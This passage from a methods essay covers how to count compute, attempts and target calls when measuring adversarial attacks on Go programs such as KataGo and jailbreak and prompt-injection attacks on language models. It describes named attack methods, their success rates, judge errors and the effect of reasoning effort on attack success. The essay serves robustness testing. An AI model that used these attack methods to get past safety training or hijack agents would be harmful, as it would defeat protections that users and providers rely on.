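The total is about 2,223 V100 GPU-days. Someone who simply added up the days would have reported less than half that figure.

These exchange rates are specific to one program and setup. In the second study, an H100, a much newer and faster processor, generated only as much data in a day as an A6000 did in 0.369 days, which makes an H100 day equal to about 0.63 V100 days. Tseng and colleagues note that they had not tuned their setup for the H100, which they hardly used. They also found that two KataGo networks ran 43% and 28% slower through a general-purpose software framework than through KataGo's own code. GPU-days therefore depend partly on how efficient the software is, and a published conversion rate may not hold for another project.

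When a run's settings were inefficient, researchers can report the compute it actually used or the compute it should have used. Tseng and colleagues chose the second for three parts of their work. They counted 238 GPU-days instead of 703 for their first iterated attacker, because they had run too few games at once. They counted 563 instead of 1,247 for the vision-transformer program, and 409 instead of 711 for the extra training of its attacker, because both had used slower high-precision arithmetic. The lower figures are better estimates of what a competent attacker would need, while the higher ones show what the researchers actually used. A report can easily include both, as theirs does.

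### Why the same attack cost 14% and then 10%

KataGo's training began with a private run on a known set of GPUs and continued as a public run on volunteers' machines. According to the history in the KataGo repository, the private run used 28 V100 GPUs for the first 14 days, 36 until day 38 and 46 until day 157, for a total of 6,730 GPU-days. Both Go studies had to estimate the public run's compute from the amount of training data it produced.

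In the first study, Wang and colleagues assumed that each row of training data took as much compute to produce in the public run as it had on average in the private one. The target had trained on 2.36 times as many rows as the private run had produced, which gave an estimate of 15,881 GPU-days. The attacker's 2,223 GPU-days were 14% of that. They described 15,881 as a lower bound because the public run used larger networks and more search, but noted that the true figure could be lower if the public run's cache was more effective.

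Tseng and colleagues then estimated the effect of both differences. They left out the first 38.5 days of the private run, when it generated data with small, cheap networks. The remaining 118.5 days cost 5,451 GPU-days and produced 760.8 million rows, or about 7.2 GPU-days per million rows, compared with 5.5 for the private run as a whole. They then multiplied the cost of each public row by 1.25 to account for the heavier search. With $D$ the number of rows the target had trained on, their estimate is

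$$6{,}730 + (D - 1{,}229{,}425{,}124) \times 1.25 \times \frac{5{,}451}{760{,}807{,}175}$$

which gives 21,681 GPU-days for this target. (For later networks, they used a multiplier of 1.75 on rows produced after another increase in search.) Making the two changes one at a time shows that each accounts for about half of the rise.

| Basis of the estimate | Target's training, GPU-days | Attack as a share |
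|---|---|---|
| Average cost per row in the private run | 15,881 | 14.0% |
| Early small networks left out | about 18,690 | 11.9% |
| Heavier search also counted | 21,681 | 10.3% |

The later figure is better supported, but the multiplier of 1.25 is rough, as Tseng and colleagues acknowledge. KataGo mixes full searches with smaller ones during training. The smaller searches grew by a factor of 1.25, from 200 visits to 250, but the full searches grew by a factor of 1.5, from 1,000 to 1,500. With a multiplier of 1.5, training the target would have taken about 24,670 GPU-days and the attack's share would be 9%. Readers can recalculate the percentage only because both studies published the GPU-days behind it.

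### Attackers on both sides of a fraction

The share is harder to interpret when the defence itself involved training attackers. Tseng and colleagues report that a9, the last attacker from the nine rounds that produced v9, used 7,337 GPU-days of compute, 26% as much as v9's 28,296.

The total for v9 consists of 21,681 GPU-days for the original KataGo network, 282 for the nine rounds of defensive training, and about 6,333 for all the attackers up to the eighth round. Without the attackers, v9 took 21,963 GPU-days, and a9's total rises to 33% of v9's. The same 6,333 GPU-days make up most of a9's total, because the researchers trained each attacker from the previous one. If they are removed from both totals, a9 needed about 1,005 new GPU-days, or 4.6% of 21,963.

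All three percentages are reasonable, but they measure different things. The 26% figure is the compute for the whole line of attackers as a share of all the defender's compute, which includes the earlier attackers because the defender had to train them. The 33% figure is the same attacker compute as a share of the compute used to train the target alone. The 4.6% figure is closest to the share needed by someone who already had the eighth attacker. Tseng and colleagues explain how they reached their total, but their paper seems to use both denominators for the atari-adversary, giving its compute as less than 5% of v9's in one place and 6% in another. The attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are 4.95% of 28,296 and 6.4% of 21,963, which would account for both figures.

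Most attackers in the second study started from an earlier one, so the treatment of inherited training affects nearly every reported cost.

| Target | Attacker | Total GPU-days | New GPU-days | Total as share of target's training | New training as share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 network | big-adversary | 3,671 | 293 | 9% | 0.7% |
| v9 | a9 | 7,337 | 1,005 | 26% | 3.6% |
| Vision-transformer program | ViT-adversary | 2,632 | 409 | 467% | 73% |

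The two figures differ widely in the vision-transformer row. With inherited training included, the attack used almost five times as much compute as the target, mainly because the original cyclic attacker had trained against a program that used much more compute. The smaller figure, which excludes inherited training, is the compute the next attacker needs if the earlier attacker's network is available to download. The larger figure is the compute needed to start from nothing with the same procedure. Reporting both avoids having to guess which attacker the reader has in mind.

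### Failed runs and tuning

The published compute total for each attacker covers only the chain of training runs that led to it. Tseng and colleagues also tried starting an attacker from KataGo's own network, but its win rate did not change over 50 million training steps. Before training v9, they tested ten mixtures of ordinary and adversarial games and several learning rates. They also tried 21 designs for the vision transformer, most of them only briefly. The compute totals for the attackers and targets they finally used exclude all of this work.

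The reported compute does, however, include effort wasted within a successful run. The researchers suspect that 420 of the attacker's 1,195 GPU-days in the fourth round against v9's predecessors were unnecessary, because they could have started it against an easier version of the target. Those days remain in a9's total. A failed experiment therefore adds to the reported compute only if someone continued from its last checkpoint.

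Tuning matters to comparisons because the best of twenty trials will usually beat the best of two, even if the methods are equally good. For language processing, *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed estimating the best result a researcher could expect after one trial, two trials and so on, and plotting it against the number of trials or the total training time. The paper found that the ranking of two models could depend on how much tuning each had received.

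The same approach would suit attacks that take little enough compute to train many times. For attacks that take much more, such as a Go attacker that needs thousands of GPU-days, a curve drawn from two or three runs would mean little. It is more useful to list the abandoned runs, the number of settings tried and the compute they used, separately from the compute used for the final attacker. Reports should list the same information for the defender. KataGo's developer completed two shorter training runs before the private run that led to the target. One used at most 35 GPUs for 7 days and the other at most 28 for 19 days, for a total of at most 777 GPU-days, or less than 4% of the later estimate for the target. Leaving them out hardly changes the attack's share, but readers can be more confident of that when the figures are public.

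### Games played and attacks by hand

By the first study's figures, the original cyclic attacker used 14% of its target's training compute, measured in GPU-days, but less than 2% as many training games (about 1.01 million, compared with 56.6 million). An average game in the attacker's training used nearly eight times as much compute as one in the target's, because Wang and colleagues kept increasing the target's search while the attacker trained. The passing attack, whose training involved no target search, used 0.13% of the target's compute and 0.16% of its games.

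GPU-days are the better measure if the attacker runs its own copy of the target and pays for the processors, while the number of games matters more if someone else runs the target and limits how often the attacker can play it. Neither figure can replace the other, because the compute used in a game depends on how long the target takes to compute its moves.

Once an attack is known, a person may be able to repeat it without a computer. The Go expert who had reproduced the original cyclic attack also reproduced several later ones after studying the attackers' games. The big-adversary had used 3,671 GPU-days in total, but he needed only three attempts to beat the December 2023 KataGo network at 4,096 visits with its strategy. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the same network with the continuous-adversary's strategy, at only 512 visits. He could carry out the gift attack when KataGo had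 a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed, probably because that attack requires very precise control over where KataGo searches.

For these attacks, GPU-days measure the compute used to find a weakness. They are a poor measure of the effort needed to exploit it afterwards, which for the expert was some study and a number of games. A test report should therefore state how many attempts a human attacker made and what material they had seen, even if those games used no compute.

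### Training-compute robustness

Tseng and colleagues use the cost of finding an attack to define how robust a target is. Suppose a target $\pi$ uses a fixed amount of inference compute $I$ per move. Its training-compute robustness at level $p$ is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_p} C(\tau)$$

where $C(\tau)$ is the compute used by a training method $\tau$, and $\mathcal{T}_p$ contains every method that produces an attacker able to beat $\pi$ in at least a share $1-p$ of games while using no more than $I$ per move. Dividing the result by the compute used to train $\pi$ gives relative training-compute robustness, which needs no unit.

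The limit on inference compute prevents an attacker from qualifying just by searching more than the target. Under the FLOP estimates above, an attacker with 600 visits qualifies against a target with 4,096 or 512 visits, but not against one with 256. A tester who compared only visit counts would wrongly rule out the matches against the 512-visit target.

A report must also state the win rate at which it measures robustness, because a higher win rate usually takes more compute. The original cyclic attacker reached 64.6% against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days of training, 94% after 1,206 and 95.7% after 2,223. KataGo's robustness at the 50% level is therefore at most 750 GPU-days, or about 3.5% of its estimated training compute. The familiar figures of 14% and 10% are for an attacker that kept training long after it was winning most of its games.

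All such figures are upper bounds. A successful attack shows that the compute it used is enough, but nobody can try every training method to rule out one that needs less. At the 50% level, the compute used to train the target is already an upper bound, since a copy of the target should win half its games against it. If the attacker can read the target's weights, it can make that copy without any training, so the robustness at this level is zero. The vision-transformer attack, counted at its full 2,632 GPU-days, does not lower the bound at the 50% level, because training the target again would take only 563 GPU-days.

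A failed or compute-intensive attack is also weak evidence that a successful attack needs a lot of compute. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo when KataGo used a lot of search. The continuous-adversary received 1,098 GPU-days of new training, mostly against versions of KataGo leading up to the December 2023 network, and won 27% of games against that network at 65,536 visits. The big-adversary won 35% at the same setting after 293 GPU-days of new training, all of it against a later network. Tseng and colleagues think the continuous-adversary had settled on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve, and that its target was not inherently harder to exploit.

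## Counting attempts and calls in tests of language models

In the Go tests, each game was one attempt. Tests of language models have no such natural unit. An attacker can ask for ten responses to one prompt, continue a conversation for five turns or run several searches in parallel, and testers differ on how many attempts to count for each.

### Failed goals and failed responses

Suppose a tester has $n$ goals and allows up to $k$ attempts at each. Let $J_{i,t}$ be 1 if the judge counts attempt $t$ at goal $i$ as a success for the attacker, and 0 if not. Then

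$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{1\le t\le k} J_{i,t}$$

A goal adds the same amount to this sum whether one attempt succeeded or all of them did. The share of individual responses that fail is instead the average of $J_{i,t}$ over all goals and attempts.

The success rate per response and the success rate per goal can differ widely. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SAGE, a defence that tells the target to assess a request before answering it. They drew 100 responses for each of 100 goals from Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model. The attacker succeeded with only 0.22% of the responses, but at least one response succeeded for 15 of the goals, so ASR@100 was 15%.

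The share of failing responses may not even rank two defences correctly. In another round on the same model, SAGE stopped 99.8% of single responses, while a separate classifier that screens requests stopped 95.6%. Over 100 attempts, the attacker succeeded on 12 goals against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. The percentages imply about 20 successful responses across 12 goals for SAGE and about 440 across 10 goals for the classifier. A gap of two goals is too small to show that SAGE is weaker, but the single-response figures suggest a much larger difference between the two defences.

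Papers do not use the names of these measures consistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that in some papers "Top-1" means the share of goals on which at least one of several prompts works, while in others it means the attack success rate of the single best prompt. If two prompts each work on a different half of the goals, the first measure is 100% and the second is 50%.

### What counts as one attempt

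He, Wen and colleagues (2026) count target calls in *Fair ASR*. Each response that the target generates independently counts as one call, so ten responses to a single batched request count as ten. Refusals count, as do responses that a filter blocks and those that the attacker collects while warming up. They chose this unit because every black-box attack has to query the target, and a tester can count the queries even when the target is a closed commercial model. Providers also limit or suspend accounts that send repeated adversarial requests, so target calls are scarce for real attackers.

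An attempt is one target call when an attack sends a single self-contained prompt, but it can take several calls when the attack is a conversation. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports "ASR@1" for attacks in which the one attempt is a conversation of up to five turns. The comparison with single-turn methods is reasonably fair because those methods received roughly as many target calls. But a reader who took ASR@1 to mean one response would undercount the target calls by a factor of up to five.

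A limit on turns does not limit the number of calls, because the attacker may retry a turn or start again. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets separate limits on turns, retries, sampled strategies and total interactions with the target. With five turns and three retries per turn, a single conversation could use 20 responses.

In a parallel search, the judge may not see every response. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran an attack called rewriting as five separate streams, each with up to five rounds of revision. The target could generate up to 25 responses per goal, but only the five final revisions were candidates for the final evaluation. The first number measures the attacker's access to the target, and the second measures how many attempts could count as a success. The target model also did the rewriting and checked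 its own answers for refusals. A report should list these extra responses separately, even though no second model was involved, because they serve the same function as calls to an attacker model.

One consistent way to count is to treat an attempt as one candidate for success and to give target calls alongside it.

| What the attacker does | Attempts | Target calls |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for 10 responses to one prompt | 10 | 10 |
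| Sends one prompt and gets a refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Holds a five-turn conversation | 1 | 5 |
| Holds the same conversation and retries every turn three times | 1 | 20 |
| Runs five streams of five revisions and submits the last of each | 5 | 25 |

### Stopping at the first success

Attackers usually stop once they succeed, and He and colleagues stop their tests there too. Stopping early does not distort ASR@k, because a goal first reached on the fourth call counts as a success at every budget of four or more calls. A single run with a limit of 100 calls therefore gives ASR@k for every k from 1 to 100, unless the attack plans its search around the limit and would behave differently with a lower one.

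Stopping early also provides a measure of speed. If $c_i(k)$ is the number of calls used on goal $i$, with $c_i(k)=k$ when every call fails, the average target calls are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(k)$$

On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 96% within 100 calls for both Best-of-N, which sends random variants of a request, and Rainbow Teaming, which uses an attacker model to build an archive of strategies. Best-of-N needed 27.4 target calls on average and Rainbow Teaming 17.9. Such averages need to be reported with the call limit, because each failed goal is counted as using the full limit. If 10% of goals never succeed, they add 10 calls to the average at a limit of 100 and 100 calls at a limit of 1,000.

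If a run stops on each goal at the first success, the share of recorded responses that succeed understates the average success rate of a single response across goals, because harder goals take more calls and make up more of the record. For example, if a response succeeds half the time on one goal and 1% of the time on another, the first goal takes two calls on average and the second takes 100. The record then holds about two successes in 102 responses, or 2%, while the average success rate across the two goals is 25.5%.

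A tester who wants both measures can draw the same number of responses, $M$, for every goal and keep them all, as the *Depth, Not Breadth* team did. If $m$ of the stored responses are successes, the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one is

$$1-\binom{M-m}{k}\bigg/\binom{M}{k}$$

If 5 of 100 responses are successes, a random 10 of them have about a 42% chance of including at least one success. Averaging this chance over goals gives an ASR@k that does not depend on the order of the responses. The method suits attacks that repeat a prompt or vary it randomly, but not attacks in which the attacker learns from each reply, because there the order is part of the attack.

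The tester should choose the budgets before the test and report all of them, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends. Otherwise, the tester could look at the results across budgets and report only a flattering one.

### The formula for independent attempts

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

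because all $k$ must fail for the attacker to fail. At $p=1\%$ the chance is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90, and above 95% from 299 onwards. The attack has not become any better at a single try.

The formula fails when the attempts are copies of each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports this problem in its own experiment. One attack turned each request into a fixed prompt, and the researchers had set the target's temperature, which controls how random its responses are, to 0 with a fixed seed. The 100 responses per goal therefore differed only because of small irregularities in how the hardware processed batches. Each looked normal, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and reran everything.

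As a simple check, they recommend counting the distinct responses for each goal and dividing the median by the number of attempts. After the repair, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests. A low ratio is a reason to look further but doesn't prove a mistake, since a filter that blocks every attempt with the same standard message also produces identical responses.

The formula for independent attempts underestimates the success of attacks that adapt to earlier replies. In PAIR, an attacker model revises its prompt after each response from the target. He and colleagues measured an average ASR of 0.8% for PAIR after one call and 29.8% after five, whereas five independent attempts at 0.8% would give about 4%. The formula overestimates success when goals differ in difficulty. Against SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, single responses succeeded 4.69% of the time, for which the formula predicts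 99% success in 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 67%.

### Eleven attacks with the same number of calls

Published attack success rates usually come from attacks run with different budgets. He et al. instead allowed each of 11 attacks up to 100 target calls per request and tested them on five models. Three of the attacks use a short list of fixed templates and run out of new prompts after five or eight calls. Best-of-N needs no attacker model and can continue indefinitely. The other seven use an attacker model to write or revise prompts.

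The ranking of two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, TAP and Best-of-N, depended on how many calls each was allowed. TAP uses an attacker model to grow a tree of candidate prompts and prune the weak ones. On 200 requests from the public test set HarmBench, TAP succeeded on 60.5% within 5 calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. At 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The early gap is 34 requests and the late one only nine, so the evidence for TAP's early lead is much stronger than the evidence that it eventually falls behind on this model.

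The averages over all five models, on a second set of 100 requests, show the same crossing.

| Target calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

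PAIR ranks third among these five attacks at 5 calls and last at 100. ReNeLLM, which has an attacker model rewrite the request before the target sees it, leads at every budget. A tester who reported only one budget would correctly show ReNeLLM in first place but could mislead readers about how the other four rank.

These figures depend on a single judge, a safety classifier called Llama Guard 4. *Depth, Not Breadth* chose not to use this kind of classifier as its judge because it can flag a response that merely echoes a harmful request. On one type of attack, the paper's judge and such a classifier disagreed by up to 40 points, in both directions. He et al.'s main conclusion, that rankings change with the budget, is more reliable than any single percentage in the table.

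### Why attacker calls need their own count

ReNeLLM's lead looks less impressive once attacker calls are included. It filters each rewritten prompt, and if the filter rejects one, the attacker model has to write another before anything is sent to the target. To reach an ASR of 60% on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed a limit of one target call per request but used an average of 17.5 attacker calls. PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls and used an average of 7.1 attacker calls. To reach 90%, ReNeLLM needed a limit of 4 target calls and averaged 30.3 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed a limit of 82 and averaged 20.0.

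Neither attack is preferable in every case. Someone who runs an attacker model at home and fears losing an account with the target's provider would prefer ReNeLLM at either level. Someone with free access to the target might prefer the alternatives. Adding the two counts would hide this choice, so He and colleagues keep them separate. They also object to converting both into FLOPs. Their count of attacker calls excludes the work done by ReNeLLM's filter and by the judge that determines when each attack stops.

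### Changing the budget and the search together

Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal on Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, with 50 requests. Rewriting reached 64% with five streams of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception, which uses a fixed template, reached 32% with one response. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five candidate responses per goal, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting, cut to one stream of up to five rounds, fell to 16%.

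It would be wrong to attribute all of this to the number of attempts. Rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its responses, so if the one remaining stream started badly, there was no other to use. Five streams of one round each would also have used five responses and might have done better or worse. Running both versions would separate the effect of fewer responses from the effect of fewer starting points. The researchers say their experiment cannot do this, and they ran it only once.

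*MT-JailBench* found similar shifts among attacks that use whole conversations. It first ran five attacks with their original settings and up to 50 interactions per goal. It then allowed at most 10 interactions, with no more than three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, it counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The results for GPT-5 were as follows.

| Attack | Up to 50 interactions, attack's own judge | Up to 10 interactions, attack's own judge | Up to 10 interactions, three judges agree |
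|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo moved from last place to second, although the attack itself did not improve. Chain of Attack depended heavily on its large budget, whereas Foot-In-The-Door barely needed the extra interactions and most of its score came from a lenient judge. On GPT-4o, Crescendo's ASR rose by 5 points when its budget shrank. A smaller budget should not help an attack, so differences of that size may reflect chance variation between runs or some other change in the settings.

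### Judge errors add up

A judge that sees more responses has more chances to make a mistake. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that attacks with many tries benefit from the judge's false positives on every query, while an attack that submits one optimised prompt benefits only once. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $k$ harmless responses is

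$$1-(1-f)^k$$

At $f=1\%$, a target that never produced anything harmful would have a measured ASR@50 of 39.5% and a measured ASR@100 of about 63%.

Missed successes do not build up in the same way, because the judge may still catch a later success. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and each response has a 0.1% chance of being a real success. The true chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 9.5%, but the judge would report success 67% of the time. With a single attempt, the judge would report success about 1.1% of the time, compared with a true rate of 0.1%.

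A judge's errors are often not independent. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into less widely used languages and translated the responses back into English. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave an average ASR of 96.0%. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the responses were gave 2.7%. In 31 of 50 responses that the researchers inspected, the target had only translated the request back. A judge that counts such responses as successes will make the same error on most attempts, so the formula for independent errors does not apply.

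Beyer and colleagues recommend checking by hand that a judge works on a new attack, for example on 100 responses. A sample of that size can reveal a systematic fault like the one with translations, but it is too small to rule out a low error rate. Even if the judge made no false positives on 100 harmless responses, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, 95% of runs of 100 attempts would contain at least one false success. To keep that figure below 5%, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 2,000 or lower.

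For attacks with many tries, inspecting the successes themselves is more efficient, and Beyer and colleagues also recommend it. When each run stops at its first success, there is at most one response to inspect per goal. If the inspector rejects that response, the tester should resume the attack from that point, because the judge's error ended the run early and a real success might have followed.

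### Two baselines

An ASR@100 combines the effect of the attack with the effect of asking 100 times. Nguyen and colleagues measured the second effect by sending 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B. With one response per request, none succeeded under any of the three judges. They then drew 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. The ASR was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a language model that scores how specific and convincing a response is. Some of the responses that passed keyword matching were incoherent. An informal manual check found real successes for about 42% of the requests.

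Chouldechova and colleagues had found a similar result with a different set of 160 requests. Repeating each request unchanged 50 times at a temperature of 2.0 gave an ASR of 83% on Llama 2-7B, while the best of 17 published attacks had reached 88% with about as many tries. The judges differed, so the five-point gap is uncertain. Many of the requests were harmless questions about subjects such as dating apps, and the model answered 31% of the set on the first try. Nguyen and colleagues' 50% is therefore the better guide to how often repetition succeeds on requests that a model should refuse.

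A test report should include two baselines, the unmodified request with a single attempt and the unmodified request with as many attempts as the attack had. If the first gives 0%, the second 50% and the attack 70%, then repetition accounts for 50 percentage points and the attack adds 20. The tester should also keep the results for each goal, because an attack may succeed on different goals than repetition alone does. An attack that uses an attacker model also uses extra compute, which matching the number of target responses does not account for.

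The temperature has to match as well. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% for most temperature settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At a temperature of 0, repeating a request gains almost nothing, so the second baseline is nearly the same as the first. He and colleagues ran every target at temperature 0 and did not include the unmodified request among their 11 attacks. Their curves show which attacks use target calls well, but not how much any of them would improve on repeating the request at the temperature people normally use.

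## Reporting the target model's own inference compute

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers has a budget much like a Go program's visits. Many developers hide this reasoning from the user. Its length is usually measured in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Counting calls to the target doesn't capture the amount of reasoning, because one call may involve a few dozen reasoning tokens or several thousand. In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) ran the same single-prompt attack on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B at several settings. The attack succeeded on 91.2% of harmful requests when the model used about 55 reasoning tokens, and on 0.2% when it used about 3,843.

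### Settings that change how much the target computes

Many developers offer a reasoning effort setting, with levels such as low, medium or high, or a switch that turns reasoning on and off. Anthropic calls its version the "effort" parameter. Such a setting influences how much the model reasons but does not fix the number of tokens it writes.

A token limit gives the tester firmer control. In budget forcing, the tester's software cuts off the reasoning at a chosen length and prompts the model for its final answer. If the reasoning ends early, the software adds "Wait" to make the model continue. An ordinary limit only sets a maximum, and a low one can end a response before the model reaches its answer. A judge may then count the unfinished response as a failed attack, so the tester should report how many responses hit the limit.

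Temperature does not set how much a model computes, but developers often recommend different sampling settings for reasoning, so a tester who switches reasoning on may change both at once. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) separates the two effects in agents facing prompt injections. When only the sampling settings changed, an agent's tendency to comply in each case stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98. With reasoning on, the correlation fell to 0.61. A list of the injections that work without reasoning therefore poorly predicts which ones work with it. Reasoning also reduced the share of the variation in outcomes that was already settled once the agent had read the injection, so a tester learns less from a single run of each case.

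A system can also use extra compute to generate several complete answers and choose among them, or to search through partial answers. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that these methods should not be treated as interchangeable amounts of one budget. A single chain of 8,000 tokens and a vote among eight 1,000-token answers produce similar amounts of text but fail in different ways. Their experiments use knowledge and mathematics questions, not attacks, but the distinction applies to both.

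Filters and checking models add computation outside the target model. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) describes a defence that separates the user's task from untrusted text, adjusts the amount of reasoning to the risk and audits the reasoning afterwards. The defence cut attack success rates from near 100% to 15% or less on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The target in such a test is the whole pipeline, so a single effort setting doesn't describe its compute budget.

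### Tests that vary both sides' budgets

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They requested different levels of reasoning from each model and measured the compute it used. They did not train the models against the attacks. In most tests, they also varied the attacker's budget.

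| Attack | Attacker's budget | Effect of more reasoning by the target |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot: the prompt contains many examples of the behaviour the attacker wants | Length of the examples in tokens | On mathematical tasks, success tends to zero at any fixed length |
| An attacker model revises its attempt after each failure | Up to 25 attempts | Success falls on mathematical tasks but not on harmful requests |
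| Soft tokens: the attacker optimises the numbers that represent the input inside the model | Number of soft tokens and optimisation steps | Success falls on nearly all tasks |
| Instructions planted in a web page | Number of planted instructions | Success falls to zero in most settings |

The mathematical tasks had an unambiguous test of success. The target had to solve a problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the target answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

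For the multiplication goal, the many-shot attack succeeded more often as the target's compute grew, then less often. Zaremba and colleagues think a target with very little reasoning could not follow the attacker's instructions properly. A tester who compared only the lowest compute levels could have concluded that reasoning makes the model easier to attack.

### Harmful requests and altered images

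On harmful requests, the attacker model succeeded within a few attempts however much the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a question, the target gave general information that its policy allowed, and the grader counted the reply as a success. If this explanation is right, the test can't show whether extra reasoning helped. More compute did make the same models more robust to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, so the result also depends on whether the attacker can adapt.

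Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar divide in 12 open-weight models. They used budget forcing to set limits between 100 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. QwQ-32B ignored injected instructions about 35% of the time at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. Its success at protecting a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit. In the first two tests, the prompt told the model what to ignore or protect, whereas in the third it had to judge for itself which requests to refuse. Both studies suggest that extra reasoning mainly helps a model apply a clear rule.

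Images that an attacker has altered pixel by pixel are another exception. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, point out that in Zaremba and colleagues' image test, more reasoning lowered the attack's success only from 46% to 39%. They propose that reasoning helps only if the model can still follow instructions when it sees the altered input. In their own test, extra reasoning helped a vision model only a little at first, but much more after they trained its image-processing component on altered images.

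### When more reasoning helps the attacker

Wu and colleagues got the opposite result when they judged the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. R1-Qwen-14B resisted injections about 90% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and less than 20% with 16,000. Part of this effect is built into the measure, because each extra token is another chance for something the attacker wants to appear, just as each extra attempt is another chance to succeed. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker who injects instructions usually cares only about the final output. But a secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked. Test reports should state whether the attacker could see the reasoning and whether the judge read it.

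Hidden reasoning can also cause harm if the model can use tools while it reasons. When Wu and colleagues simulated this, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls 100% of the time with a limit of 100 tokens and about 87% of the time with a limit of 8,000.

An agent must also be competent enough to carry out the attacker's task. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) gives this as the reason Qwen-Flash was easier to hijack with reasoning on. In banking tasks, the success rate of one type of injection rose from 33% to 66%. Success rates also rose for nearly all the other combinations of attack and task, although the rate for one attack on a workplace messaging agent fell from 90% to 85%.

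Hoang and colleagues' attack produced increases and decreases on different models.

| Target | ASR with less reasoning | ASR with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.2% at low effort (55 tokens) | 6.9% at medium effort (484 tokens) |
| GPT-5 | 33.7% at low effort (595 tokens) | About 51.5% at medium effort (1,732 tokens) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 98.8% with reasoning off | 76.3% with reasoning on (over 1,600 tokens) |
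| Qwen 3.6 35B | 43.5% with reasoning off | 95.2% with reasoning on (over 2,400 tokens) |

Hoang and colleagues credit the GPT-OSS result to training that teaches a model to recall and apply safety rules as it reasons. They believe GPT-5 has the same kind of training, yet its ASR rose between low and medium effort, so the training can't be the whole explanation. Their 99.0% baseline for GPT-5 without reasoning equals their figure for GPT-5 Chat, a separate model, so the drop to 33.7% may partly reflect a change of model. All these results come from one attack, and the settings might rank differently under another.

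### Requested effort and tokens used

In Hoang and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about 120 reasoning tokens at every effort level, and the attack success rate stayed between 93.7% and 96.2%. The test hardly changed how much the model reasoned, so it doesn't show whether extra reasoning protects the model. Without the token counts, a reader might conclude that it doesn't.

An attacker can also change how much the target model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less than usual, which made it easier to attack, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Attackers can also make the reasoning longer. Fortune (2025) reported on a study in which attackers hid harmful requests behind long sequences of harmless reasoning, and their success rate rose from 27% to at least 80% as the reasoning got longer.

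Zaremba and colleagues found that raising the requested reasoning level usually made attacks less successful. But at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than on typical cases. Both can be true because a confusing attack may make the model reason longer and also fail to resist. A tester who plotted the ASR against response length could therefore wrongly conclude that a larger budget makes attacks more successful. It is safer to plot results by the setting the tester chose and report the tokens used at each setting.

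### Defaults and active safeguards

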